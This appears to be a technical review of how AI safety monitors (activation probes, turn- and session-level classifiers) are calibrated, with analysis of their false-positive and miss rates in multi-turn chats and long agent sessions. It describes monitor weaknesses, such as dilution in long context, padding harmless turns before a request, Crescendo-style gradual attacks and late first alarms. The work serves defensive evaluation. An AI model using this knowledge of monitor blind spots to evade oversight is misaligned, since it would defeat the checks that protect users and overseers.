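In the final two-stage system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, then determines whether the system refuses. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so about one escalated query in 110 was flagged.

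The second stage can correct the probe only where the two make different mistakes. On attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for benign queries, where shared errors would cause false alarms.

Anthropic's announcement presents 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines it as the refusal rate on all queries, some of which may have been harmful, so the figure is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate per query.

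### Repeat flags for one user

A rate of 0.05% means 500 flags in a million queries, but it doesn't show how many people receive them. Suppose 1,000 users send 1,000 queries each:

| How the 500 flags are spread | Users flagged at least once | Average flags per flagged user |
|---|---|---|
| Independently across queries | 39% | 1.3 |
| All on users who get 50 each | 1% | 50 |

In the first case, many users get an occasional refusal. In the second, ten people have one query in 20 refused, and nobody else is affected. Sessions raise the same problem, since with 20 queries per session, a rate of 0.05% per query could mean that 1% of sessions have one flag each or that 0.1% have ten each. Dependence doesn't change the average compute used by the second stage, which is determined only by the total share of traffic the probe escalates.

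Flags probably concentrate on certain users, because people's work keeps them on the same subjects. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, because it handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. This shows how one group can get most of the interruptions, though the handoffs were deliberate policy and not evidence of classifier error. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic advises developers to log blocked requests and look for patterns in the false positives.

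Safety reports can leave out the same information about test prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a test in which Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Without the number of such responses, we know only that the rate per response is between 4 and 20 out of 1,640, or 0.2% to 1.2%. To describe a monitor's effect on users, a company would need to report the share of users and sessions flagged, and how many flags each received.

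### A probe trained on its eight highest windows

In April 2026, He and colleagues adapted Anthropic's training method for the probe mentioned in the previous section. They keep the 16-token averages $\bar z_t$ but train on the mean of the eight highest:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top } 8} \bar z_t$$

For benign exchanges they add a penalty on the weighted variance of the window scores:

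$$\frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the window scores, weighted by the same $p_t$, so high-scoring windows count most. He and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.01 and add it to the cross-entropy of $z_{\text{seq}}$. They don't apply the penalty to harmful exchanges, because harm can appear in separate places and doing so tended to make detection worse.

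Requiring several high-scoring windows does little to reduce the effect of a short burst, because the windows overlap. A burst of up to nine high-scoring tokens raises the mean of the top eight windows as much as it raises the highest window, and a burst of 16 raises the mean 88% as much. The rule also applies only in training. In use, the probe again relies on an exponential average, and a single crossing of the threshold triggers an alarm.

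He and colleagues compared their probe with mean, softmax and attention probes, Google's rolling-window attention probe and Anthropic's probe, as well as with fine-tuned language models. They mainly measured the area under the ROC curve with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, which emphasizes performance when false alarms are rare. The table gives this measure as a percentage, averaged over two biology test sets:

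| Training objective | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weighted loss | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Anthropic's loss with variance penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Eight highest windows with variance penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

Most of the gain came from training on the eight highest windows. On Llama, the full method almost matched a fine-tuned language model, which scored 82.40. The gain was much smaller in chemistry, where the score on Llama rose from 78.93 to 81.68 and the new method's results varied by about 2.6 points between training runs.

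The 35.55% gain at a false-positive rate of 1% is relative, so it would raise a catch rate of 50% to about 68%. The false-positive rate is per exchange and was measured on each test's own benign examples, so the result doesn't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would still give 1% on new traffic. A rate of 1% is ten times the rate Cunningham and colleagues used on WildChat.

### Whether the tests separate the two kinds of false signal

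He and colleagues built one test for misleading keywords. They had a language model use 64 terms associated with biological weapons in innocent prompts, such as crossword clues, translation requests and typo corrections, and kept the 448 prompts that looked clearly harmless. All the probes did worse on this test than on the main ones. The new probe beat Anthropic's by only 1.53 percentage points of AUC on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen, and ranked second on both models. He and colleagues report only AUC on this test, so the results don't show how many of the 448 prompts each probe would flag at a fixed threshold.

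The gain was larger on an in-house set of harmful and benign biology conversations. The published averages imply that, on Qwen, Anthropic's loss scored about 35 and the new method scored 66.88. On the other biology set, where the benign examples were WildChat conversations, Anthropic's loss scored 86.66 and the new method scored 94.07. Google's rolling-window probe, run on Llama, scored 93.41 on the WildChat set and 19.58 on the in-house set. A test with mostly unrelated benign conversations can therefore miss a serious weakness on technical ones.

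The biology conversations come closest to testing sustained signals, but they can also contain brief ones. He et al. don't report how many false alarms came from a single term and how many from a long stretch of moderately high scores. There is little reason to expect the variance penalty to reduce the second kind. If a benign conversation scores 1 in every window, the variance is zero and so is the penalty, leaving only the cross-entropy to push the scores down.

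He and colleagues acknowledge that their probe still does worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms. It also failed on benign exchanges about a game where the player spreads a virus. To separate the two kinds of error, they could write pairs of benign conversations of the same length, one mentioning a dangerous pathogen once and the other discussing it throughout. Running both through the probe at the same threshold would show which kind the new training reduces.

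## Safety detectors run on every turn of a conversation

Anthropic's 0.05% is a rate per query. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) published error rates per turn and per conversation for one detector. They trained a classifier to mark the user turns that push a conversation towards an unsafe outcome. They call it a probe, although its input is encodings from a separate text model, ModernBERT, rather than the chat model's activations. They ran it on 587 finished conversations that sound dangerous but have no harmful aim, so every turn it marked was a false positive.

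### From the turn rate to the conversation rate

The classifier wrongly marked 731 of the 3,683 user turns (19.8%). At least one marked turn appeared in 248 of the 587 conversations (42.2%). The conversations average 6.3 user turns, so independent errors would have affected many more of them:

$$1 - (1 - 0.198)^{6.3} \approx 75\%$$

| | Independent errors | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with at least one marked turn | 75% | 42.2% |
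| Marked turns per affected conversation | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The errors cluster in certain conversations, so a conversation has the equivalent of about 2.5 independent chances of an error instead of 6.3. If each conversation has its own error rate and those rates follow a beta distribution, the two measured figures imply a correlation of just under 0.5 between errors on any two turns of the same conversation. The classifier probably adds to this correlation, because its small transformer lets each turn's score depend on the rest of the conversation.

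Variation in conversation length also lowers the share of conversations with at least one error. The chance of an error rises more slowly with each added turn, so the extra turns in long conversations raise the share less than the missing turns in short ones lower it. If half the conversations had 3 turns and half had 9.5, independent errors would affect 68% of them. Without clustering, the share would fall to 42% only with an extreme mixture, such as 70% of conversations having a single turn and the rest about 20, so clustering must explain most of the gap.

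The same arithmetic applies to a model's own failures. In *TAF-MED* (2026), language models gave unsafe answers to users who planned to treat themselves in 26.4% of first turns, 63.0% of second turns and 53.1% of third turns. If failures had been independent across turns, 87% of the conversations would have contained at least one unsafe answer, but the measured share was 71.6%.

Subramanian and colleagues wrote their 587 conversations around 199 scenarios, so the conversations are not independent either. Resampling whole groups of related scenarios gives a 95% interval of 36.2% to 48.1% for the conversation rate, compared with about 38% to 46% if the conversations are treated as independent. The wider interval implies that the 587 conversations provide roughly as much information about the rate as 265 independent ones.

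The same model has a second output, a trajectory-level detector that makes one decision about the whole conversation. It wrongly flagged 120 of the 587 conversations (20.4%, interval 15.8% to 25.3%). The two outputs have different tasks and thresholds, so this doesn't show that making a single decision halves the false alarms. Subramanian and colleagues chose the detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of benign conversations in their development data, and it flagged 5.5% of the ordinary benign test conversations. The rise to 20.4% comes from harder material. Clustering between turns can't cause it, because the detector makes only one decision per conversation.

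### How many turns to score at once

A detector that runs on every turn can score the latest turn alone or include earlier ones. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja et al., 2026) compares these choices using GradSafe, an existing method for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and computes the gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that would make that opening more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the average gradient for known unsafe prompts.

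Sheta and colleagues slid a window of one or more user turns along each conversation and kept the highest score. They also scored the full history as a single text. The attacks were 537 human-written jailbreak conversations, and the benign set was 2,000 WildChat conversations of similar lengths. The model was Llama 3.1 8B.

| Text scored at once | AUC, all conversations | AUC, seven or more user turns | Attacks caught when 10% of benign conversations are flagged |
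|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.810 | 0.862 | 50.8% |
| Two turns | 0.787 | 0.863 | 42.3% |
| Three turns | 0.761 | 0.837 | 40.0% |
| Full history | 0.738 | 0.741 | 32.0% |

The last column covers conversations of all lengths. More context made the detector worse, which Sheta and colleagues attribute to dilution. As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose a harmful turn's gradient points exactly along the unsafe direction, and each benign turn adds a gradient of equal length at right angles to it. If the benign gradients are also at right angles to one another, a window of $W$ turns with one harmful turn scores $1/\sqrt{W}$, which is 0.58 for three turns and 0.32 for ten. If the benign turns share a subject and their gradients all point the same way, the scores fall to 0.45 and 0.11. Dependence between the benign turns would make dilution worse, because gradients that point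 the same way have a larger sum than gradients at right angles.

The main evidence for dilution is that single-turn scoring did much better than full-history scoring on long conversations. Full-history scoring, however, did no worse on those conversations than on the whole set (0.741 against 0.738).

The ranking also did not hold in other tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, full-history scoring was the best option, but its AUC was only 0.591, and the others were even closer to chance. Crescendo is an automated attack method that escalates through innocent-looking questions. Against its attacks on Llama, single-turn scoring had an AUC of 0.502 and three-turn scoring had an AUC of 0.305. The user turns in those attacks looked safer than ordinary WildChat turns, and the detector never reads the model's replies, where the harmful text appears.

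### Thresholds that depend on length

Sheta and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds for length, because a longer history leaves more room for dilution. They didn't test such thresholds or publish false-positive rates by length, and AUC within one length group can't show whether the threshold should change with length.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold for long conversations depends on how the detector scores them. If the conversation's score is the maximum over single turns, a benign conversation of 20 turns has 20 chances to cross the threshold, so keeping its false-alarm rate down requires a higher threshold. If the detector scores the full history at once, the rest of the conversation can dilute an attack and pull its score towards the benign ones. Catching long attacks then requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

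Length is also only one way in which calibration data can differ from real traffic. Sheta and colleagues set a threshold using 183 synthetic benign conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel, most of them two turns long. With three-turn windows, it flagged 8.7% of those conversations and 90.85% of the WildChat ones. With full-history scoring, the rate rose from 15.3% to 90.65%. Full-history scoring produces one score per conversation, so extra chances of an alarm can't explain that rise. The scores themselves must have shifted, through subject matter, length or both. (A few of the WildChat flags may be correct, since some of the conversations contain jailbreak templates.)

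### A threshold that detected a second turn

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes detectors designed to use earlier turns of the conversation. They use three signals, which measure how far the subject has moved from the opening, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether it is refusing less often. One detector takes a weighted sum of the signals. Another feeds them, with a few other features, into a small recurrent network that updates an internal state after each turn. For both detectors, the conversation's score is the highest score at any turn.

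They first set the weighted sum's threshold on CoSafe, a collection of attack conversations. Every gradual attack in it had three user turns, and every other conversation had one. One-turn conversations can't drift from their opening, so they scored almost zero, and a threshold of 0.018 separated them from the gradual attacks. The same threshold flagged all 120 benign multi-turn conversations in a sample from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

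The threshold mostly detected whether a conversation had a second turn. When Mishra and colleagues compared attacks and benign conversations of three turns each, the weighted sum had an AUC of 0.083, so the benign conversation scored higher in about 92% of attack-benign pairs. Any change of subject raises the score, and ordinary users change the subject often.

Mishra and colleagues then recalibrated on their own benchmark, where attacks and benign conversations all have eight user turns, and tested on 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. They report a false-alarm rate of 0% for the weighted sum. For the network, they report 11.6% or 20.0%, depending on which version of the benchmark was used to set the threshold. Their results table gives 0% instead of 11.6% but agrees on the 20.0%.

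The weighted sum's 0% is doubtful too. Its listed thresholds, 0.994 and 0.643, are the same as the network's, although each detector was supposed to have its own. A weighted sum can reach 0.994 only when all three signals are near their maximum, so at that threshold it would hardly ever flag anything, harmful or benign.

A later version of the network, trained to ignore attack type, flagged all 1,000 ShareGPT conversations at a threshold of 0.476. At 0.492 it flagged none of them and still caught every attack in the benchmark's test set. Setting the threshold above all 1,000 benign scores is sound for similar traffic, since a new conversation exchangeable with these would have at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding them all. But the benign scores all lie within a band 0.016 wide, so if a model update raised them all by that much, the detector would flag every one of these conversations.

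### What memory buys and what it costs

Some attacks are visible only across turns, and averaging turn scores can't detect them. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) gives the example of four turns that each score 0.5 against a threshold of 0.7. Their weighted average stays at 0.5 however long the attack goes on. Corll instead takes the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that matched a suspicious pattern, with bonuses for other warning signs. The four turns then score 0.95. In a test on 588 attacks, nearly all assembled from known attack phrases, this rule caught 90.8%. It also flagged 1.20% of 10,066 benign conversations.

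A single match raises the score more early in a conversation, because it makes up a larger share of the turns so far. If the rule runs after every turn, a match worth 0.5 scores 0.95 in the opening turn. The same match at turn ten, after nine clean turns, scores 0.545 and does not trigger the rule. The published false-positive rate comes from conversations with at least three user turns, so it may understate how often the rule would stop a conversation at its first turn.

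Recurrent detectors use a learned state to carry signs of an attack from one turn to the next. The detector in *DeepContext* (2026) caught 83% of attacks, after 4.24 turns on average. Azure Prompt Shield, one of the services that often assess prompts in isolation, caught 11% in the same test. Average detection time can be misleading, because a detector that catches only the obvious attacks can have a low average.

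The cost is easiest to see in a simple memory that keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its old value and adds the new turn's score:

$$m_t = \lambda\, m_{t-1} + s_t$$

Even if the turn scores $s_t$ are independent, $m_t$ soon has a lag-1 autocorrelation of $\lambda$. Schessl found the same kind of persistence in running totals, where it comes from the arithmetic. A mistaken score of $e$ still contributes $\lambda^k e$ after $k$ more turns. In this invented example, the alarm sounds when $m_t$ reaches 1. The attack scores 0.3 on every turn, and the benign conversation scores 0 except for one mistaken score of 2.

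| Fraction kept, $\lambda$ | Turn at which the attack raises an alarm | Benign turns flagged because of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1 |
| 0.5 | Never | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5th | 4 |
| 0.95 | 4th | 14 |
| 1 | 4th | All the rest |

Without memory, the detector misses the attack. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 0.95 catches it one turn sooner but makes the false alarm more than three times as long. If the first alarm ends the conversation, the alarm's length doesn't matter, but early errors still do. For example, with $\lambda = 0.95$, a mistaken score of 0.8 at one turn and a harmless 0.3 at the next give a total of $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.06$.

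Memory also makes scores depend on turn number. Suppose benign turns score 0.05 on average at every turn number. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the average of $m_t$ is 0.05 at the first turn, 0.40 at the tenth and 0.87 at the fortieth. Even if the per-turn scores are i.i.d., the values of $m_t$ are neither independent nor identically distributed, and a fixed threshold of 1 will produce more false alarms late in a conversation. Subtracting a small allowance at each turn, as a CUSUM chart does, would limit this build-up but also weaken the signal from a slow attack.

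Mishra and colleagues suggest another form of memory, in which an alarm clears only after the score has stayed low for some time. This stops an attacker from resetting the detector with one harmless message. Innocent users who trigger an alarm also stay flagged for longer, which matters if the response to an alarm is extra confirmation steps or a stricter model.

### Checking calibration by turn number

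An error rate pooled over all turns can hide a high error rate at one turn. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trivia questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 6.4 percentage points at the first turn and 26.4 at the second. When the turns were pooled, the gap was only 9.4 points, probably because underconfidence at one turn cancelled overconfidence at another. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose measuring the error separately at each turn.

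The same check works for a safety monitor's false-positive rate. A developer runs the monitor on benign conversations not used to set the threshold, groups the turns by their position in the conversation, and calculates the share flagged in each group. In the invented numbers below, two monitors each flag 200 of 20,000 benign turns, a pooled rate of 1%.

| Turn number | Conversations | Benign turns | Flagged by monitor A | Flagged by monitor B |
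|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 30 (0.3%) |
| 6–10 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 (1.0%) | 50 (1.0%) |
| 11–20 | 400 | 4,000 | 40 (1.0%) | 80 (2.0%) |
| 21–40 | 50 | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | 40 (4.0%) |

Monitor A's rate is the same at every turn, but Monitor B's rises as the conversation goes on, so its single threshold is too high for early turns and too low for late ones.

Before changing monitor B's threshold, the developer should find out whether position is the cause. The 40 flags in the last row come from 50 conversations, and two conversations with 20 flags each could account for all of them. If so, resampling whole conversations would give a very wide interval. People who talk to a model for 40 turns may also discuss different subjects from those who stop after five. If the long conversations already have a high flag rate in their first five turns, the cause is who has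 long conversations or what they discuss, and a threshold based on turn number would not address it.

If position is the cause, the threshold can depend on the current turn number but not on the conversation's final length, which is unknown while the conversation is running. Each range of turns then needs its own calibration data. The last row has only 50 conversations, but 59 are needed to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, even with one decision per conversation. A threshold that rises with turn number also gives attackers a reason to pad a conversation with harmless turns before the real request, so the developer should test it on padded attacks too.

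A developer can instead use one threshold for every turn and set it using whole conversations. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does this to limit the share of attacks that go undetected. Its guarantee allows any dependence between turns, but it applies to the conversation as a whole and does not specify how errors are split between early and late turns.

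## A cyber-misuse probe on long agent sessions

Reflection AI also set a monitor's threshold using whole sessions, and it published error rates for both whole sessions and their parts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes this monitor, the Iris Cyber Probe. It gives a score at every token and looks for both requests for help with cyberattacks and the help itself. It reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model and Reflection's first with open weights. Reflection released Beam in October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

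The training set has 52,387 conversations with a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. Just over half come from deployment, a third from simulated attacks and the rest from two data vendors. Another 6,390 conversations are used for validation and 6,282 for testing. Alfano and colleagues kept each group of related conversations in the same split to prevent leakage. The test set has 3,619 of these groups.

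### Stateless and stateful probes

A stateless probe scores each token from that token's activation alone. A stateful probe also uses earlier positions, through averaging, attention or recurrence. Anthropic's 16-token average is therefore stateful, though it covers only a short span.

The Iris probe is recurrent. It takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one of Beam's layers, compresses them to 64 features $x_t$, and uses these to update a state $m_t$ of 128 numbers:

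$$g_t = \sigma(W_g x_t + b_g), \qquad m_t = (1-g_t)\,m_{t-1} + g_t\,(W_m x_t + b_m)$$

The gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state the new token replaces. The simple memory in the previous section kept a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its old value. Here the fraction kept is $1-g_t$, which changes from token to token and differs for each of the 128 numbers in the state. If a gate stays at 0.01, half of the old value is gone after 69 tokens. At 0.0001, that takes about 6,900 tokens, while a gate near 1 replaces almost all of the old value at once. Training can therefore produce a probe that retains information about a suspicious request through a long run of tool calls and still lowers its score when the model refuses.

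This unit, called minGRU, comes from *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024). Its gate depends on the current token but not on the previous state, so training can process all the tokens of a session in parallel. The whole probe has 349,697 trainable parameters, about 94% of them in the compression step.

### Labels for parts of a session

A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then labelled each chunk by answering a fixed set of policy questions, using only the conversation up to that point. If it was unsure of an answer and the possible answers led to different verdicts, it left the chunk unlabelled and the chunk served only as context. The training set has 1,041,072 labelled chunks, of which 22% are harmful.

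The training loss is Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss, applied within each chunk instead of across a whole exchange, with a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1. At that temperature, a token whose raw score is 0.5 above another's gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight, so nearly all the loss falls on a chunk's highest-scoring tokens. This suits how the probe is used, because a chunk's score is its highest token score.

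### Calibrating in two steps

Benign requests and benign assistance (the model's reasoning, replies and tool calls) have different score distributions, so the probe needs a threshold for each. A limit on the share of sessions flagged can't determine both, since many pairs of thresholds would meet it. Alfano and colleagues fix the difference between the two thresholds first and then move them together:

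1. Find the request threshold that 1% or 5% of benign request chunks in the validation data exceed, and do the same for assistance.
2. Subtract the matching threshold from every chunk's score. The result is the chunk's margin.
3. Give each session the highest margin of any of its chunks.
4. Choose an offset so that at most 1% or 5% of benign validation sessions have a margin at or above it, and add this offset to both thresholds.

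In an invented example, the first step gives thresholds of 1.0 for requests and 3.0 for assistance. A benign session's highest-scoring request is 0.4 and its highest-scoring assistance chunk is 2.8. The margins are -0.6 and -0.2, and the session's margin is the larger of the two, -0.2. If the offset is -0.5, the final thresholds are 0.5 and 2.5, and the session raises a false alarm because the assistance chunk scores above 2.5.

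Alfano and colleagues use the session as the unit because a single false flag can interrupt a benign session. The validation data had 3,846 benign sessions, so the 5% setting allowed 192 of them to be flagged, with no margin for sampling error. Gao's procedure instead requires an upper confidence limit on the rate to stay within the allowed rate. At 95% confidence, that would allow only about 170 flags if the 3,846 sessions were independent, and fewer if they were related.

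### Chunk rates and session rates

At the 5% setting, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test set and flagged 5.44% of the benign sessions. Its false-positive rate depends heavily on the unit:

| Benign unit | Share flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|
| All benign chunks | 10.83% |
| Benign chunks in harmful sessions | 21.0% |
| Chunks in benign sessions | 0.80% |
| Benign sessions | 5.44% |

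A limit on flagged sessions usually requires a stricter threshold than the same limit on flagged chunks, but here the reverse seems to have happened. The first step allowed 5% of benign chunks to be flagged, but the final thresholds flagged 10.83%, so the offset almost certainly lowered the thresholds. This is because about half of the benign chunks belong to harmful sessions. The probe often flags these chunks, which count towards the chunk rate but not towards the rate for benign sessions.

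Some of the flags in the 21.0% may be correct. Alfano and colleagues read flagged chunks of this kind and found that many appeared to contain harmful content that the labelling model had missed. They didn't count these chunks or change the labels. A state that stays high after a harmful request would also produce such flags.

The rates also imply that a benign session averages about 13 scored chunks. If each chunk had an independent 0.80% chance of a false flag, about 10% of benign sessions would have at least one. The measured rate is 5.44%, about half that, and flagged benign sessions average two flagged chunks. Clustering and the wide variation in session length probably both contribute to the difference.

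Dependence matters more for the precision of these estimates. Alfano and colleagues resampled whole groups of related conversations and got a standard error of 0.63 percentage points for the 10.83% rate. If the 91,585 benign chunks were independent, the standard error would be 0.10 points. The chunks carry about as much information about this rate as 2,400 independent ones. By the same calculation, the 3,454 benign sessions are equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones.

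Monitors with similar session rates can have very different chunk rates:

| Monitor, 5% setting | Harmful chunks detected | Harmful sessions detected | Benign chunks flagged | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris probe | 93.1% | 94.1% | 10.83% | 5.44% |
| Stateless probe | 83.3% | 92.7% | 8.74% | 5.27% |
| Attention over all earlier tokens, fixed query | 88.4% | 93.0% | 16.73% | 6.02% |
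| Kimi K3 reading the text | 72.7% | 92.6% | 7.21% | 5.85% |

The stateless probe found almost as many harmful sessions as the Iris probe, but its detection rate for harmful chunks was about ten percentage points lower. Memory seems to help mainly with locating harm inside a session. Kimi K3, a large language model, did worst on chunks, but the comparison favours the probes because their training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels.

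The stricter setting flagged 0.98% of benign test sessions, close to its 1% target. At that setting, the Iris probe detected 65.0% of harmful chunks and 80.2% of harmful sessions.

### When the first alarm comes

A session counts as detected even if the alarm comes late. At the 5% setting, the first alarms in the 2,828 harmful test sessions fell as follows:

| First alarm | Harmful sessions | Share |
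|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| In the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56% |
| After the first harmful chunk | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

In 963 sessions, or 34%, the probe had therefore raised no alarm by the end of the first harmful chunk. This is hard to guess from the chunk detection rate of 93.1%. The probe missed about 1,725 of the 25,004 harmful chunks in the test set. The chunk rates leave out system messages, so some first harmful chunks may not be among those 25,004. If they all are, they account for more than half of the misses, and the miss rate was at least 34% for a session's first harmful chunk but only about 3% for later ones.

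Later chunks may be easier to detect because the user's purpose has become clear, or because the probe's state carries earlier evidence forward. A harmful session contains nearly nine harmful chunks on average, so the pooled rate mostly reflects the later ones and hides the difference. An operator who wants to stop an attack before the model helps with it needs the rate for first chunks.

### The same threshold on different traffic

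Alfano and colleagues then kept the thresholds fixed and ran the probe on 3,217 benign sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. The probe flagged 18 sessions (0.56%) at the 5% setting and three at the 1% setting.

The benign sessions in the main test set were chosen to be challenging, whereas SWE-chat contains ordinary software work. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected the *SWE-chat* sessions from public code repositories whose developers had agreed to log them. Developers' most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, and over 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands, mostly for handling files and versions. Baumann and colleagues warn that these developers are early adopters and may not represent all users of coding agents. People who know their sessions will be public may also avoid sensitive security work.

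The false-positive rate also varied between sources within the main test set. Alfano and colleagues give percentages for each source, and most of the counts below are inferred from those percentages and the published totals.

| Benign sessions | Flagged at the 5% setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat coding sessions | 18 of 3,217 | 0.56% |
| Simulated sessions | 35 of 1,413 | 2.48% |
| Deployment sessions | 126 of 1,818 | 6.93% |
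| Handshake (vendor) | 16 of 166 | 9.64% |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | 11 of 57 | 19.30% |

The Gray Swan rate is very uncertain. Its standard error is 8.57 percentage points, so the 57 sessions are equivalent to only about 21 independent ones. The difference between coding and deployment sessions is much too large to be sampling error.

These are session rates, so the differences between them come from the distribution of scores, not from clustering. The overall rate is an average of the rates for each kind of traffic, weighted by how common each kind is. If 90% of an operator's benign sessions resembled SWE-chat and 10% resembled the deployment sessions, the probe would raise false alarms in $0.9 \times 0.56\% + 0.1 \times 6.93\% \approx 1.2\%$ of benign sessions. If sessions like the deployment ones grew to half of the benign traffic, the rate would triple to 3.7%, even with the same probe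 and the same scores within each kind of traffic.

A threshold calibrated on one mix can therefore be too strict or too lenient for another. An operator with mostly coding traffic and a 5% budget could lower the threshold and catch more attacks, while a company serving security researchers might have to raise it. The deployment sessions in the test set can't replace an operator's own traffic, because 45% of them contain harmful chunks, far more than one would expect in ordinary use.

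### Detection and false alarms in long sessions

To see how detection changes over a session, Alfano and colleagues grouped chunks by the number of tokens before them. They used only the simulated sessions, to keep the data source constant. They measured detection by partial AUC over false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Both probes and language-model classifiers scored lower in the groups with more preceding tokens. The Iris probe had the highest estimate in every group.

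Only 29 sessions reached 128,000 preceding tokens, so the last estimate is imprecise. Alfano and colleagues also caution that length alone may not be the cause, because the content differs between groups. Late chunks may come from more complicated projects, for example. Harm also usually starts early in these data. Among the 1,369 harmful sessions from simulations and vendors, only 91 have their first harmful chunk after more than 8,000 tokens. The results therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who does innocent work for 100,000 tokens before making a harmful request.

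To see how false alarms vary with length, they divided the SWE-chat sessions into six groups by length. The longest session has 1.02 million tokens, more than four times the maximum length in training. Beyond 128,000 tokens, the Iris probe flagged a smaller share of sessions than the stateless and fixed-query attention probes did. But it raised only 18 false alarms across the six groups, so a moderate rise with length could easily go unnoticed. The group of longest sessions has 339 members, and even if the probe had flagged none of them, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate would extend to 1.1%.

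The low overall rate still shows that taking a maximum over a very long session doesn't have to cause constant false alarms. By contrast, Google's 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 82% of benign prompts filled with code to almost a million tokens. The two results are not directly comparable, because most SWE-chat sessions are much shorter and Google set its threshold on short prompts. The Iris threshold was set on whole sessions, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long, so it already allowed for many chances of a false alarm.

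### Chunk labels and session labels

Alfano and colleagues also tested whether chunk labels were worth the effort. They trained pairs of recurrent probes with the same design and starting point. One probe in each pair learned from chunk labels, and the other from a single label for the whole session, which was "harmful" if any chunk was. They repeated this at three learning rates and measured the partial AUC for chunks and for sessions:

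| Learning rate | Training labels | Requests | Assistance | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| 0.0003 | Session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |
| 0.001 | Chunk | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| 0.001 | Session | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.960 |
| 0.003 | Chunk | 0.889 | 0.843 | 0.939 |
| 0.003 | Session | 0.596 | 0.624 | 0.950 |

Probes trained on chunk labels were far better at locating harm, while those trained on session labels were slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any. This is probably because the session-label loss doesn't penalize a high score on a harmless reply if the session is harmful elsewhere, so training doesn't push the probe to lower its score after an attack. That hurts its ranking of chunks but not its ranking of sessions, which depends only on the highest margin. The session-label advantage is 0.011 to 0.017 and appears at all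 three learning rates, but the three results are not independent because every pair used the same training data and starting point.

The better choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If the first alarm ends the session, later scores don't matter, and session labels are cheaper and may work slightly better. But a probe trained on them may raise the alarm at the wrong moment, since the loss doesn't specify where in the session the score should be high. Reflection wants to steer the model towards a safe answer and then let the session continue. The score therefore has to fall once the model has refused, and only chunk labels train the probe to lower it.

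## Agent verifiers and a maintenance monitor calibrated on whole trajectories

Reflection chose its session thresholds by counting flagged benign sessions, but that count alone doesn't guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate for new ones. Three papers from 2026 calculate thresholds with such a guarantee. They treat a whole session as one example and assume that sessions are exchangeable or, for the stronger guarantees, independent. The scores within a session can depend on one another in any way, because the calculation uses only one number or one curve per session.

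### A threshold from each run's highest score

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) sets thresholds for verifiers, models that score an agent's work after every step. The goal is to stop runs that will end in a wrong answer, so a false alarm means flagging a successful run, the equivalent of a benign session.

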